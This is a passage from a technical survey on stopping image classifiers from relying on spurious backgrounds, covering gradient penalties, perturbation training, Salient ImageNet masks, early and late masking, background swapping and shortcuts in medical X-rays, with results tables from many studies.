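The two-cue model shows how large the perturbation has to be when background and bird always match. The background cue has size 1 and the bird cue 0.3. With α = 1 and r = 0.5, half of the background's signal survives even the worst perturbation, and the initial gradient on the background weight is still 2.5 times that on the bird weight. With r = 2, the perturbed background indicates the wrong class, and its gradient cancels the one from the original images, so the background weight stays at zero and the model learns only the bird. For Waterbirds, this suggests that perturbations must be comparable to the difference between water and land, and that faint noise would not be enough.

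### Many copies of the same cue

Random noise works poorly when many background features carry the same information. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, all equal to the label in training. The one relevant feature equals the label plus an error with variance 1/K, so a larger K means a more precise feature. After Avg-Ex training with noise of variance 1, each irrelevant feature has weight 1/(D + K) and the relevant one has weight K/(D + K).

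With D = 100 and K = 10, the relevant feature gets only 10/110, or 9%, of the weight, while the irrelevant ones together get 91%. This is because the noise is different on each irrelevant feature, so most of it cancels when the model averages them. The average of the 100 irrelevant features has a noise variance of 0.01, well below the relevant feature's 0.1. The noise on each irrelevant feature would need a variance of 10 for the relevant feature to get half the weight.

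Heo and colleagues take the example as a warning about all three methods, because the worst change is hard to find when the background has many pixels. The calculation covers only random noise. In a linear model, a worst-case search would shift all 100 features in the same direction, so the changes would add up instead of cancelling. In a neural network the search could well fail, so they also tried adding the gradient penalty to PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex.

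### Results on digits, leaves and skin

All methods had performed about equally well on the original Decoy MNIST, so Heo and colleagues made a harder version. A block of colour fills half of the image, on a randomly chosen side of the digit, and the colour indicates the correct digit in training but a different digit at test. Every pixel in that half predicts the training label, much like the repeated features in the linear example. The leaf images come from the sugar beet task of Schramowski and colleagues. In the skin images, half of the benign cases contain a coloured patch. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over three runs. For digits and leaves, the groups are the classes.

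| Training method | Digits | Leaves | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Group DRO | 28.1% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% |

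On the digits, neither perturbation nor the gradient penalty was enough alone, but together they nearly solved the problem. Heo and colleagues examined the networks' input gradients to find out why. With the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the colour block was tiny (0.0023) but still 26% as large as the gradient on the digit, so the penalty had made the network less sensitive to both. With IBP-Ex, the gradient on the block was much larger (6.7) but only 5% as large as the gradient on the digit. The combined method kept the gradient on the block low, both in absolute terms and relative to the gradient on the digit.

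Worst-group accuracy rose with the size of the perturbation, as the two-cue model suggests. With PGD-Ex and the gradient penalty together, it was 30.0% for r = 0.1, 91.3% for r = 1 and 95.8% for r = 3. PGD-Ex also helped a small vision transformer, raising its worst-group accuracy from 8.1% to 37.4%, while a penalty on the transformer's attention maps left it at 8.1%.

The size of the gain over the gradient penalty is less certain. In a separate test of different penalty strengths, the gradient penalty alone never exceeded 36.2%, below the 46.2% in the main results. One row of that test repeats the group DRO figures, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error. The gain also seems specific to the harder digits. On the original Decoy MNIST, Ghitu and colleagues found that adding IBP-Ex to the gradient penalty raised worst-group accuracy by only 2.6 points.

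The leaf results favour methods that train on altered backgrounds. Like Schramowski and colleagues, Heo and colleagues replaced the background of each test image with one average colour. A network trained on perturbed backgrounds may handle such an image well partly because it has already seen unnatural backgrounds. In a second test, they added random noise to the background. With mild noise, the gradient penalty alone did about as well as its combination with PGD-Ex (66.1% and 67.2%). With very strong noise, the combination did clearly better (50.8% compared with 34.8%). These tests show reduced dependence on the background, but neither uses natural backgrounds like those in photographs taken outside the laboratory.

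Heo and colleagues state that the combined methods beat their components on every dataset, but on the leaf images PGD-Ex alone did slightly better than PGD-Ex with the gradient penalty. On the skin images, most differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which was 7.4 points for the gradient penalty.

A test on the skin images shows that the networks still used the shortcut. When Heo and colleagues replaced each coloured patch with a uniform colour close to that of the surrounding skin, accuracy on those benign images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after PGD-Ex and from 98.5% to 81.6% after IBP-Ex. Adding the gradient penalty to IBP-Ex raised accuracy on the altered images only to 82.5%. The IBP-Ex guarantee covers only changes up to r, and the change from removing a patch can be larger.

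### Keeping the gradient small across a region

Two of the researchers behind these experiments, Wicker and Piratla, later worked with Ghitu on a method that merges perturbation with the gradient penalty. Instead of requiring the right answer on perturbed images, it penalises the largest background gradient found anywhere within the permitted changes:

λ · max ‖m · ∂f/∂x‖, computed at x + m·e with every |eᵢ| ≤ r.

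The example score 3b² − 2b³ − 0.5 has a slope of zero at land and water but 1.5 halfway between them. The ordinary penalty does not detect this slope, but a search that reaches the halfway point would. If the background gradient stays below g throughout a region, moving a distance d within that region can change the output by at most g·d, and this bound has no curvature term.

Ghitu and colleagues again approximate the maximum by random sampling, search or guaranteed bounds. On the leaves, the version with guaranteed bounds reached 82.3% worst-group accuracy, compared with 76.0% for IBP-Ex with the gradient penalty. Random sampling did best on the skin images, with 78.2% compared with 70.9%, but it reached only 66.5% on the leaves and varied there by 29 points between runs. The version with guaranteed bounds also lost accuracy quickly when the number of layers changed, so it may need new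 tuning for every network.

Ghitu and colleagues found that IBP-Ex, like the gradient penalty, depended on weight decay, although Heo and colleagues had recommended IBP-Ex as a way to avoid strong smoothing. With the best weight decay for each method, worst-group accuracy on Decoy MNIST barely depended on how many training images had masks, but it fell quickly when they changed the weight decay. Only the version with guaranteed bounds worked equally well without weight decay, as long as some images had masks.

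To test the effect of errors in the masks, Ghitu and colleagues enlarged, shrank and moved the marked shortcut regions. Enlarging them did the most harm, because the penalty then also suppressed core features, while shrinking them had little effect. They conclude that a few accurate masks are more useful than many poor ones. In a bird photograph, an outline that cuts off part of the bird may therefore do more damage than one that includes some water.

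### Masks for ImageNet

Drawing accurate masks for a dataset as large as ImageNet would take an enormous amount of work. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) reduced this work by asking people to judge the features of a trained network instead of outlining objects. The network was a ResNet-50 trained on perturbed images, because such networks' features tend to correspond to things people can recognise, such as a bird's head or a patch of water.

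For each of 232 ImageNet categories, Singla and Feizi selected the five features that contributed most to the network's score. They showed crowd workers the five images that activated each feature most strongly, along with heatmaps and altered copies that exaggerated the feature. Five workers decided by majority vote whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious. For each feature, Singla and Feizi then took the 65 images in the category that activated it most strongly and used the feature's heatmaps as masks, which gave them masks for 52,521 images.

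In a second study, workers compared the heatmaps for the strongest and weakest responses among those 65 images. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that both sets showed the same thing. The masks still have soft edges and often cover only part of the object. The procedure also misses cues without a location, and it can only find features that the network has learned and that rank among the top five.

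The masks revealed a shortcut much like the one in Waterbirds. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes (male ducks) with 95.4% accuracy. Adding noise to any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise in any one core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points.

In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) extended the collection to all 1,000 categories and more than a million images. They then trained ResNet-50s on images with random noise outside the core mask, which is essentially Avg-Ex. Training only on images with noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy on clean images, so they left the noise out of a random half of the batches. They also tested the gradient penalty, alone and with the noise.

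They measured "core accuracy" with noise outside the object and "spurious accuracy" with noise on it. A network that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) is core accuracy minus spurious accuracy, divided by the largest difference possible given their average. Dividing is meant to correct for differences in how well networks tolerate noise.

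| Training method | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

As in the digit experiment, the combination did better than either method alone, this time with no loss of clean accuracy. But core accuracy is measured with the same kind of noise, in roughly the same places, as was used in training. RCS corrects for a model's general tolerance of noise, but not for training with noise in the background. Some of the gain may therefore come from the similarity between the training and the test.

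Heo and colleagues used six of the categories, about 600 images, to test PGD-Ex on a larger pretrained network, a ResNet-18. Standard training gave an RCS of 0.48 and a clean accuracy of 96.4%. RCS rose and accuracy fell with the gradient penalty (0.53 and 88.3%), PGD-Ex (0.59 and 93.8%) and both together (0.65 and 94.6%). The test set had only about 150 images, so these differences in accuracy correspond to a few pictures. On a similar task, the search version of Ghitu and colleagues' method reached an RCS of 0.69 with no loss of accuracy.

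Singla and colleagues also caution against removing all context. In one of their examples, a flame helps a network recognise a match that lies mostly outside the picture. For each category, they compared the images a network correctly identified with those it wrongly assigned to that category. In 84 categories, the wrongly assigned images had stronger spurious features and weaker core features, which suggests that the spurious features caused the errors. In 17 categories the pattern was reversed, so the spurious features probably helped.

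### Perturbing the whole image

Ordinary adversarial training searches for harmful changes anywhere in the image, including the object, so it needs no masks. But it also gives the network no information about which part of the image to use. Singla and colleagues found that ResNets trained this way had a lower average RCS than standard ones (0.38 compared with 0.44), so resistance to small changes across the whole image evidently does not stop a network from relying on the background.

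Chen and colleagues add guidance about location to adversarial training. Their method perturbs the whole image and penalises changes in both the prediction and its Grad-CAM heatmap. Another loss term trains the heatmap to match a guide map, and further terms encourage consistent behaviour on blends of two images from the same class. To avoid drawing masks, they use a greyscale copy of the image as the guide map. This is a poor substitute for an object mask because it marks bright areas as important. For a dark bird against a bright lake, it would direct the heatmap to the water.

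The method made the classifier much more resistant to deliberate small perturbations, but the guide map contributed little. On Caltech101, a collection of object photographs, accuracy under attack was 38.5% with standard training, 98.2% with the full method and 97.3% with the guide map removed. Across eight datasets, removing the guide map improved accuracy under attack on five and lowered it on two.

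Testing on a different photograph collection is more relevant, because the usual backgrounds change too. Chen and colleagues trained on Caltech101 and tested on three other collections with the same five categories. On VOC2007, standard training reached 48.0% and their method with greyscale guides reached 46.6%. Guides labelled by people raised this to 56.8%, and added 2.0 and 6.4 points on the other two collections. Accurate information about the object's location made more difference in this test than it did under attack.

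## Hiding or replacing the background

Adding noise to a background leaves much of it visible. A more direct use of the mask is to remove the background completely or replace it with another. Neither method needs a heatmap. In the simplest version, a program fills everything outside the bird with a plain colour, trains the network on the resulting pictures and tests it on whole photographs. This removes the shortcut from the training set, but the network doesn't learn to ignore it when it reappears in the whole photographs.

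### Training on masked images

In the two-cue model, suppose the background weight starts at 0.5, left over from earlier training on other pictures, and the bird weight starts at zero. Masking sets the background feature to zero, so the gradient for the background weight is also zero, and the weight stays at 0.5 however long training lasts. If the pictures have random backgrounds instead, half of the backgrounds contradict the label, and the first training step, with a learning rate of 1, lowers the background weight to about 0.38.

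Masked pictures also look unlike photographs. A network that has only seen cut-out birds has never had to pick out a bird among branches or waves. The network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained only on grey backgrounds did much worse on ordinary images than on grey ones. Masking also leaves a sharp outline around the object, so the network may come to rely on a silhouette that is easy to see on a blank background but hard to see in a forest.

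In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) measured how much masked training helps. They trained only the last layer of pretrained networks to name the 200 species in the original CUB photographs, then tested the networks on the same species against Waterbirds backgrounds. The masks came from a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as bird or background. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network, ViT is a vision transformer, and B and L stand for the base and large sizes. The figures are accuracies over all 200 species, not worst-group accuracies.

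| Network | Whole in training and test | Masked in training only | Masked in test only | Masked in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 66.0% | 67.2% | 68.5% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 66.8% | 73.7% | 70.7% | 82.8% |
| ViT-B | 76.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% | 86.9% |
| ViT-L | 80.8% | 84.7% | 85.6% | 88.3% |

Masked training alone raised accuracy on whole test images by one to seven points, but it lowered accuracy on the original photographs, where ConvNeXt-B fell from 88.0% to 84.4%.

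In *Causal Feature Alignment*, Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues found a similarly small gain on handwritten digits whose background colour predicted the class in training. Blanking or cropping away the background raised accuracy from 59% to 63% when the colour no longer matched the class. They marked the digits only roughly, so some background colour probably remained in the training pictures, which makes this weaker evidence than the bird experiment. Context masking also did worse than the best heatmap penalty in Setpal and Liu's comparison.

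### Masking at test time as well

The last column of the table shows the results when the program also masks the test images. The classifier then receives no background pixels, and the test images look like the training images. With this change, ConvNeXt-B gained 14 points instead of one.

The drawback is that the segmentation network has to run on every new image, and its mistakes carry over to the classifier. Aniraj and colleagues measured segmentation quality with the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true masks divided by the sum of their areas. The score for birds was 96% on the original photographs and 92% on the Waterbirds backgrounds, so the segmentation network was slightly worse on unfamiliar backgrounds.

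Masking the background only at test time requires no retraining, but it can lower accuracy on images where the background helps the classifier. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) reports a test on 1,000 Waterbirds images. Filling in the background raised worst-group accuracy from 70.5% to 78.1% but lowered accuracy on the two groups with matching backgrounds from about 98% to 89%. Part of that drop is intended, since masking removes a shortcut that helped on those groups, and part may come from the images looking unnatural.

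The object is also unusually easy to find in Waterbirds, because the bird is usually near the middle of the image. In *A^2* (2026), a classifier that used only a centre crop of each image, with no mask, reached 94.9% worst-group accuracy with the largest DINOv2 network. With a small DINOv2 network, the centre crop gave 78.7% and random crops gave 32.4%. A high Waterbirds score is therefore weak evidence that a method needed its masks if it also used a large pretrained network.

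### Masking pixels and masking features

Aniraj and colleagues distinguish early masking, which applies the mask to the pixels before they enter the network, from late masking, which lets the network process the whole photograph and then deletes the features at background positions. Late masking avoids unnatural input pictures, but information about the background still reaches the classifier.

Suppose a layer replaces each cell's value with the average of its own value and its neighbour's. A bird cell holds 0.2 and the water cell beside it holds 1, so both become 0.6. Deleting the water cell after this layer still leaves 0.6 in the bird cell, 0.5 of which came from the water. Each further layer brings in information from farther away. A vision transformer mixes information even faster, because every patch of the image can exchange information with every other patch in each layer.

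On the 200-species task with Waterbirds backgrounds, the difference was largest when Aniraj and colleagues trained the whole network instead of only the last layer:

| Network | No mask | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, last layer only | 66.0% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B, whole network | 76.2% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B, last layer only | 76.7% | 76.6% | 86.9% |
| ViT-B, whole network | 68.4% | 74.8% | 88.8% |

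Late masking worked almost as well as early masking in the fixed convolutional network, where features still correspond closely to places in the image, but had no effect in the fixed transformer. The transformer classifiers used a summary token, an extra set of numbers that collects information from all the patches. When the researchers trained the whole transformer and classified from the patches alone, without this token, late masking reached 84.5%, compared with 89.2% for early masking.

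They also moved the mask to different depths. In the small ConvNeXt, accuracy was 77.2% with the mask after the last stage, 81.2% one stage earlier and 88.0% on the pixels. In the large ConvNeXt, moving the mask one stage earlier made almost no difference (79.4% and 79.7%), while masking the pixels gave 88.2%.

The same research group later measured worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds itself. *Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) reports 97.2% for early masking and 84.0% for late masking with the true bird outlines. With outlines from an automatic method that detects the most prominent object, accuracy was 95.2% and 83.3%. Early masking with automatic outlines was still 11.2 points more accurate than late masking with the true ones.

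### How deep the background can still be removed

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measured where in a network this leakage becomes a problem. They ran a trained classifier on a Waterbirds image and on a copy with the same bird but with the original background removed or replaced. They then reran the classifier on the original image, but at one chosen layer they overwrote the features at background positions with those from the copy. Their measure of removability was 1 if this changed the class score as much as changing the background in the image itself did, and 0 if it had no effect.

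Overwriting the background positions removed most of the background's influence in early layers but little in deeper ones. Wang and Lu call the point after which removability stays low "evidence lock-in". They found it in 90.8% of the cases they tested with a ResNet-50, at a median depth of 61% of the way through the network, and in 93.1% with a vision transformer, at a median depth of 57%. The exact depth depends on their threshold for "low", and they tested only images in which the background clearly affected the prediction. Still, much of the background's effect has moved to other positions by the last layer, which explains why a mask there does so little.

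In most cases, traces of the background began to spread before their influence could no longer be removed locally. Evidence Reset acts between these two points. For each image, one small added network picks a layer, and a second reconstructs what the features at background positions would have been without the original background. The classifier stays fixed. Averaged over the two architectures, worst-group accuracy was 75.8% with standard training, 91.4% when the reset always happened at the best single layer, and 93.8% when the layer varied by image. Evidence Reset still needs a mask for every test image.

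Removing the background from the input of the same classifiers gave only 85.7%, and accuracy on images with matching backgrounds fell from 98.1% to 93.0%. This doesn't contradict the advantage of early masking, because Wang and Lu had not trained these classifiers on masked images. They must also have removed the background in two different ways, which weakens their comparison. They score each method by how far its prediction remains from the prediction for the background-free copy, as a fraction of the original distance. Direct removal scored 0.36, but it would have scored zero if it had removed the background exactly as in the copy.

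### A transformer with hard masks

The background can be masked early without creating an unnatural picture. Aniraj and colleagues (2025) built iFAM, a two-stage transformer that blocks the background inside the network from the first layer onwards. The first stage divides the whole image into a few object parts and a background. The second stage classifies the image using only the patches that belong to the parts.

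iFAM blocks the background during attention, the step in which each patch takes a weighted average of information from the others. The network computes a score for every pair of patches, and each weight is proportional to the exponential of the score. iFAM sets the score to minus infinity whenever either patch belongs to the background, which makes the weight zero, so no background patch can contribute to a bird patch in any layer.

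To hide the background completely, the mask must be strictly 0 or 1, since a weight of 0.05 on the water would still let some of it through. But a 0-or-1 choice gives the first stage no useful gradient to learn from. The program uses the hard mask to compute the prediction but treats it as a soft mask when computing gradients, so errors in the second stage can still improve the choice of region.

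iFAM reached 97.0% on the worst group of Waterbirds with eight parts, almost the same as early masking with true outlines, although it trained on class labels alone. However, the same pretrained transformer, DINOv2, reached 95.8% after ordinary training on the whole images, so hard masking could add very little. The 200-species task separates the methods better. Ordinary training of the whole network gave 68.4% on Waterbirds backgrounds, iFAM gave 86.2%, and early masking with a segmentation network gave 88.8%. Removing iFAM's second stage, which turns it into a late-masking method, lowered its accuracy by ten points.

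The guarantee covers only the second stage. The first stage processes the whole image, and Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that in related methods the choice of region can encode the class. Like ALIGN, iFAM has to find the object from the labels, so it lacks the information that a drawn mask provides. It partly compensates with assumptions about the shape of parts and a bias towards treating the image's edges as background, which suits images where the bird is centred.

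These assumptions were not always enough on a set of cat and dog photographs, where most cats in the training set were indoors and most dogs were outdoors. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with four parts but fell to 78.8% with eight, one of which consistently marked indoor furnishings. Deleting that part at test time raised accuracy to 81.7%. This correction is easy because the parts are visible, but a person has to notice the problem first.

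### Aligning the features of whole and masked images

A network does not need masks at test time if it learns to process a whole photograph as though the background were absent. Venkataramani and colleagues train for this directly with Causal Feature Alignment. Viviano and colleagues had earlier proposed a related method, ActDiff, for medical scans.

The method starts with a network that has had standard training. For each image with a mask, a fixed copy of this network computes the features of the bird alone. The network then trains on the whole image with the loss

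L = 1 − cos(φ₀(x_bird), φ(x)) + λ · (label error).

φ₀ denotes the fixed feature layers, φ the feature layers being trained, x the whole image, and x_bird the image without its background. The cosine is 1 when the two feature vectors point in the same direction, so the first term is zero when the background has no effect on that direction. The last layer stays fixed during training.

This avoids the main problem of masked training, because the background stays in the training images and the network has to learn to discard it. It relies on the original network recognising cut-out birds well. Tests by Kirichenko and colleagues with birds on grey backgrounds showed that this is a safe assumption on Waterbirds.

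Venkataramani and colleagues report 93.0% worst-group accuracy when they gave Segment Anything, a general segmentation program, a box around each bird. They also tried a procedure that required less human work. The program proposed masks for everything in the picture and chose one by comparing them with the network's heatmap, and a person only checked the choice. When a network has learned a shortcut, its heatmap often lies on the background, so the mask that overlaps it least is often the bird. The proposed mask was right in 96% of cases, and worst-group accuracy was 92.6%.

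They chose the images for masking at random within each class, so fewer than 1% of the masks came from the rarest group. Accuracy improved markedly when the share of training images with masks rose from 10% to 20%, but little after that. Worst-group accuracy rose almost steadily during training, which reduces the need for mismatched validation images to decide when to stop.

They tested the network on birds in front of new scenes, such as mountains and dams, to check whether it had only learned to ignore lakes and forests. Its accuracy stayed at 93%, while that of a network with a retrained last layer fell from 92% to 84%. On ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad categories, accuracy with randomly exchanged backgrounds rose from 72.2% to 78.4%. The network's accuracy on the objects alone was about 85%, so the backgrounds still lowered its accuracy somewhat. Setpal and Liu's lower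 result for this method on Waterbirds-100 also suggests that alignment is less complete when the training set has no mismatched images.

### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

If each kind of bird appears equally often on water and on land, the background doesn't predict the label. Masks can be used to build such a training set from one in which the background predicts the label perfectly.

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, do this with masks for only a small part of the data. One person marked the birds in 287 Waterbirds training images, about 6% of the set, by selecting squares on a grid of 16 by 16. This took a little over four hours, or less than a minute per image. The rest is automatic:

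1. A small network learns from the 287 examples to tell bird squares from background squares, then labels every training image. A strict threshold decides what goes into the bird cut-out, so that little background comes with it. A looser one decides what to delete from the background, so that no part of the bird stays behind.
2. An image-generating network fills the hole where the bird was.
3. During training, the program rotates, resizes or moves each bird and pastes it onto a random background from the collection.

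The program picks one of the two classes at random and takes a background from an image of that class. This gives roughly equal numbers of water and land scenes for either kind of bird, and it doesn't require labels for the backgrounds.

Roder and Schweighofer trained on Waterbirds with and without its 240 mismatched images. They compared background swapping with a 2021 method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg that uses exact outlines for every training image. That method trains the network to keep its answer when the background is filled in and to drop it when the bird is filled in. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs.

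| Method | ResNet-50, all images | ResNet-50, no mismatched images | ViT, all images | ViT, no mismatched images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.9% | 33.4% | 63.1% | 21.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% | 80.7% | 20.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% | 87.7% | 20.9% |
| Chang and colleagues | 85.7% | 79.1% | 78.5% | 45.5% |
| Background swapping | 93.0% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.8% |

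With all images available, background swapping was about as good as the best published results for last-layer retraining. Its main advantage was in training without mismatched images, where it lost about one point while the methods that depend on rare groups did worse than standard training. Roder and Schweighofer chose training settings on the full training set, partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, and then reused those settings. They did this for every method, so it can't explain the gap.

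Waterbirds also favours the method because its test images are cut-out birds on new backgrounds, which the swapped training images closely resemble. The dog pictures in Spawrious come from an image generator and contain no pasting, and results there were good but less even. In the setting where each breed had its own usual background, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 72.5% on the medium version and from 71.7% to 81.4% on the hard one, but did not improve on the easy one. In the hard setting where groups of breeds shared backgrounds, it rose from 51.3% to 64.3%, slightly below the 66.7% for the method of Chang and colleagues.

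Roder and Schweighofer tested how good the masks had to be. Grids of 8 by 8 squares or fewer were too coarse. Marking every square that contained any part of the bird did little harm, but marking only squares entirely inside the bird lowered accuracy sharply. Ghitu and colleagues found the same asymmetry with gradient penalties. The quality of the filled-in backgrounds mattered much less. Filling the hole with the average colour of the remaining background lowered accuracy by only about two points.

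Some of the composites show animals at impossible sizes or in impossible places. This did no visible harm in these tests, though Roder and Schweighofer advise checking for it where mistakes are dangerous. Swapping backgrounds also can't remove a shortcut that is on the object itself.

### How much annotation is necessary

Segmentation programs now outline objects well enough that drawing the outlines by hand is no longer the main difficulty. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested automatic outlines with a procedure called OCCAM. A segmentation program outlines everything in a Waterbirds test image. OCCAM cuts out each region, places it on grey, enlarges it and passes it to CLIP, which compares it with the names of the 200 CUB species. OCCAM then keeps one region and reports whether its best-matching species is a waterbird or a landbird.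 Neither the segmentation program nor CLIP is trained on Waterbirds.

| How OCCAM chose the region | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mask, whole image | 83.6% |
| Region with the most confident prediction | 78.6% |
| Region on which five CLIP models were least uncertain | 86.8% |
| Region with the highest probability for the true label | 96.0% |
| True bird outline | 96.7% |

The 96.0% result shows that automatic outlines can be almost as good as true ones, but users could not obtain it on new images because the program used the correct label to choose the region. The program could in principle have picked a patch of water because water suits the label, but when Rubinstein and colleagues checked 100 images, it had chosen something other than the bird in only five. Without the label, the gain over using no mask shrank from 12.4 points to 3.2, so the hard part is deciding which of the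 outlined regions is the object.

Choosing the right outline is much easier for training images, because their labels are available. A program could use the labels to choose among automatic outlines, provided that the classifier it relies on has not learned the shortcut. Causal Feature Alignment and background swapping can benefit from this because they need masks only for training, whereas test-time masking needs a correct choice for every new, unlabeled picture.

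Naming the object is often enough to get a mask. Roder and Schweighofer gave the prompt "dog" to SAM 3, a recent version of Segment Anything that accepts text, and it failed to find a dog in fewer than 0.1% of the Spawrious images. They expect such programs to do worse on industrial or scientific images, which look different from the programs' training data. In those fields, someone may still have to mark a few hundred examples by hand, which took half a working day for birds.

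Cutting out objects can also show how much of a failure is due to the background. CounterAnimals contains natural photographs of animals in either common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, or less common ones. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the photographs with less common surroundings. When Rubinstein and colleagues removed the backgrounds, again using the true label to choose regions, a gap of 8.5 points remained. More than half of the difference therefore seems to come from the animals themselves being harder to recognise in those photographs, which no mask would correct.

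## Medical images, where the shortcut may have no location

Medicine is the main practical case for object masks because networks trained on medical images often learn shortcuts, and radiologists and dermatologists can mark the region that matters for a diagnosis. *Reducing Reliance on Spurious Features in Medical Image Classification with Spatial Specificity* (Saab, Hooper and colleagues, 2022) describes several known cases. One network detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) as well as experts did, but it relied on chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat the condition. On X-rays without tubes, it did no better than a first-year resident. A pneumonia network relied on traces of the hospital, such as its scanner hardware, because pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals in the training data. A melanoma network responded to the ink marks that surgeons often draw on suspicious skin.

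The chest tube shortcut matters because it fails for patients without a tube. The network is most useful for these patients, since those with a tube have already been diagnosed.

### Shortcuts with and without a location

A mask of the diseased area can mostly exclude a chest tube or an ink mark, because each occupies particular pixels, but a scanner's contrast affects the whole image. Suppose most of the sick patients in the training set went to scanner B, which makes images 20% brighter than scanner A. Lungs with an average brightness of 0.5 on scanner A would have 0.6 on scanner B, and blacking out everything else would leave this difference intact. A network could then identify the scanner from the lungs alone, and its heatmap would lie entirely inside the mask, where no heatmap penalty applies.

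Other diseases can also act as shortcuts inside the mask. *RoentMod* (2025) describes networks that use one finding in a chest X-ray as evidence for another because the two often occur together. A lung mask can't separate them if both are in the lungs.

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, note that networks can tell a patient's sex and race from brain scans, although clinicians generally can't say which features reveal them. To test whether a network uses such a cue, they train two more networks, one for the same diagnosis on balanced data and one to predict the patient's sex. They divide the heatmaps of all three into regions and rank the regions by importance. If the tested network's ranking is closer to the sex classifier's than the balanced network's is, the tested network is probably using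 sex as a shortcut. The comparison can also indicate whether the cue is confined to a few regions or spread across the image, which would be useful to know before having masks drawn. The method needs labels for the suspected cue and assumes that the heatmaps are faithful.

A simpler test removes the relevant region. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, after blacking out a rectangle around the lungs. The networks still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia, where 0.5 is chance. Simple models that used only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.72 and 0.60. A radiology resident who looked at images without lungs found only 2 of 35 cases of disease.

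These results are strong evidence that X-rays contain shortcuts outside the lungs, but the mask itself may have supplied some of the information. In a similar test on photographs of the retina, Sourget and colleagues trained a network on images showing only the optic disc, where glaucoma is visible. When they slightly enlarged the visible area only in the glaucoma images, the AUC rose to 1.0, which shows that a network can also use the size of a mask as a shortcut.

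### The design of the red herring study

Viviano and colleagues tested whether masks help with both kinds of shortcut. Using a ResNet-18 and ten random seeds per method, they compared standard training with five alternatives: the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues, GradMask (which penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores), training on masked images, and two methods of their own.

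One of these is ActDiff, short for activation difference. For each training image x, a program makes a copy in which the pixels outside the mask are in random order. The shuffling destroys any shapes in the background but keeps its range of brightness. The loss is

L = label error + λ · ‖h(x_masked) − h(x)‖

where h stands for the numbers the network computes in a late layer, after averaging its features over the image. The penalty is small when scrambling the background makes little difference to these numbers. Causal Feature Alignment later used a fixed copy of the network to process the masked image, whereas ActDiff uses the network in training for both images. The shuffled copy also keeps the scanner's overall brightness, so ActDiff gives the network no reason to ignore it.

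The other new method is adversarial. A second network is trained to predict from the late-layer activations whether the image was masked, and the main network is trained to make this impossible.

Training with the two gradient penalties had been unstable on the artificial task of counting crosses, but networks trained with ActDiff, the adversarial method or masked images all learned to count instead of relying on the box in the corner. Accuracy generally rose with the overlap between heatmap and mask, except that networks trained on masked images were accurate even though their heatmaps still highlighted the box. The box had been masked out of their training images, so they had not learned to associate it with a label.

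The two X-ray tasks were more realistic. In the site task, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from PadChest and from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in the United States. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from NIH, and the test set reversed these proportions. The mask was a circle that hid the edges of the image, where the two collections visibly differed.

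In the view task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, front to back or back to front. The direction changes how the lungs, shoulders and torso look. In training, 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view, and at test 90% had the other. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia.

### Better accuracy without better heatmaps

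The overlap figures below compare the mask with an equally large area where the input gradients are highest. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers. The last two columns give results for versions of the tasks in which site or view was unrelated to disease.

| Training method | Site: AUC | Site: overlap | View: AUC | View: overlap | Unrelated site: AUC | Unrelated view: AUC |
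|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
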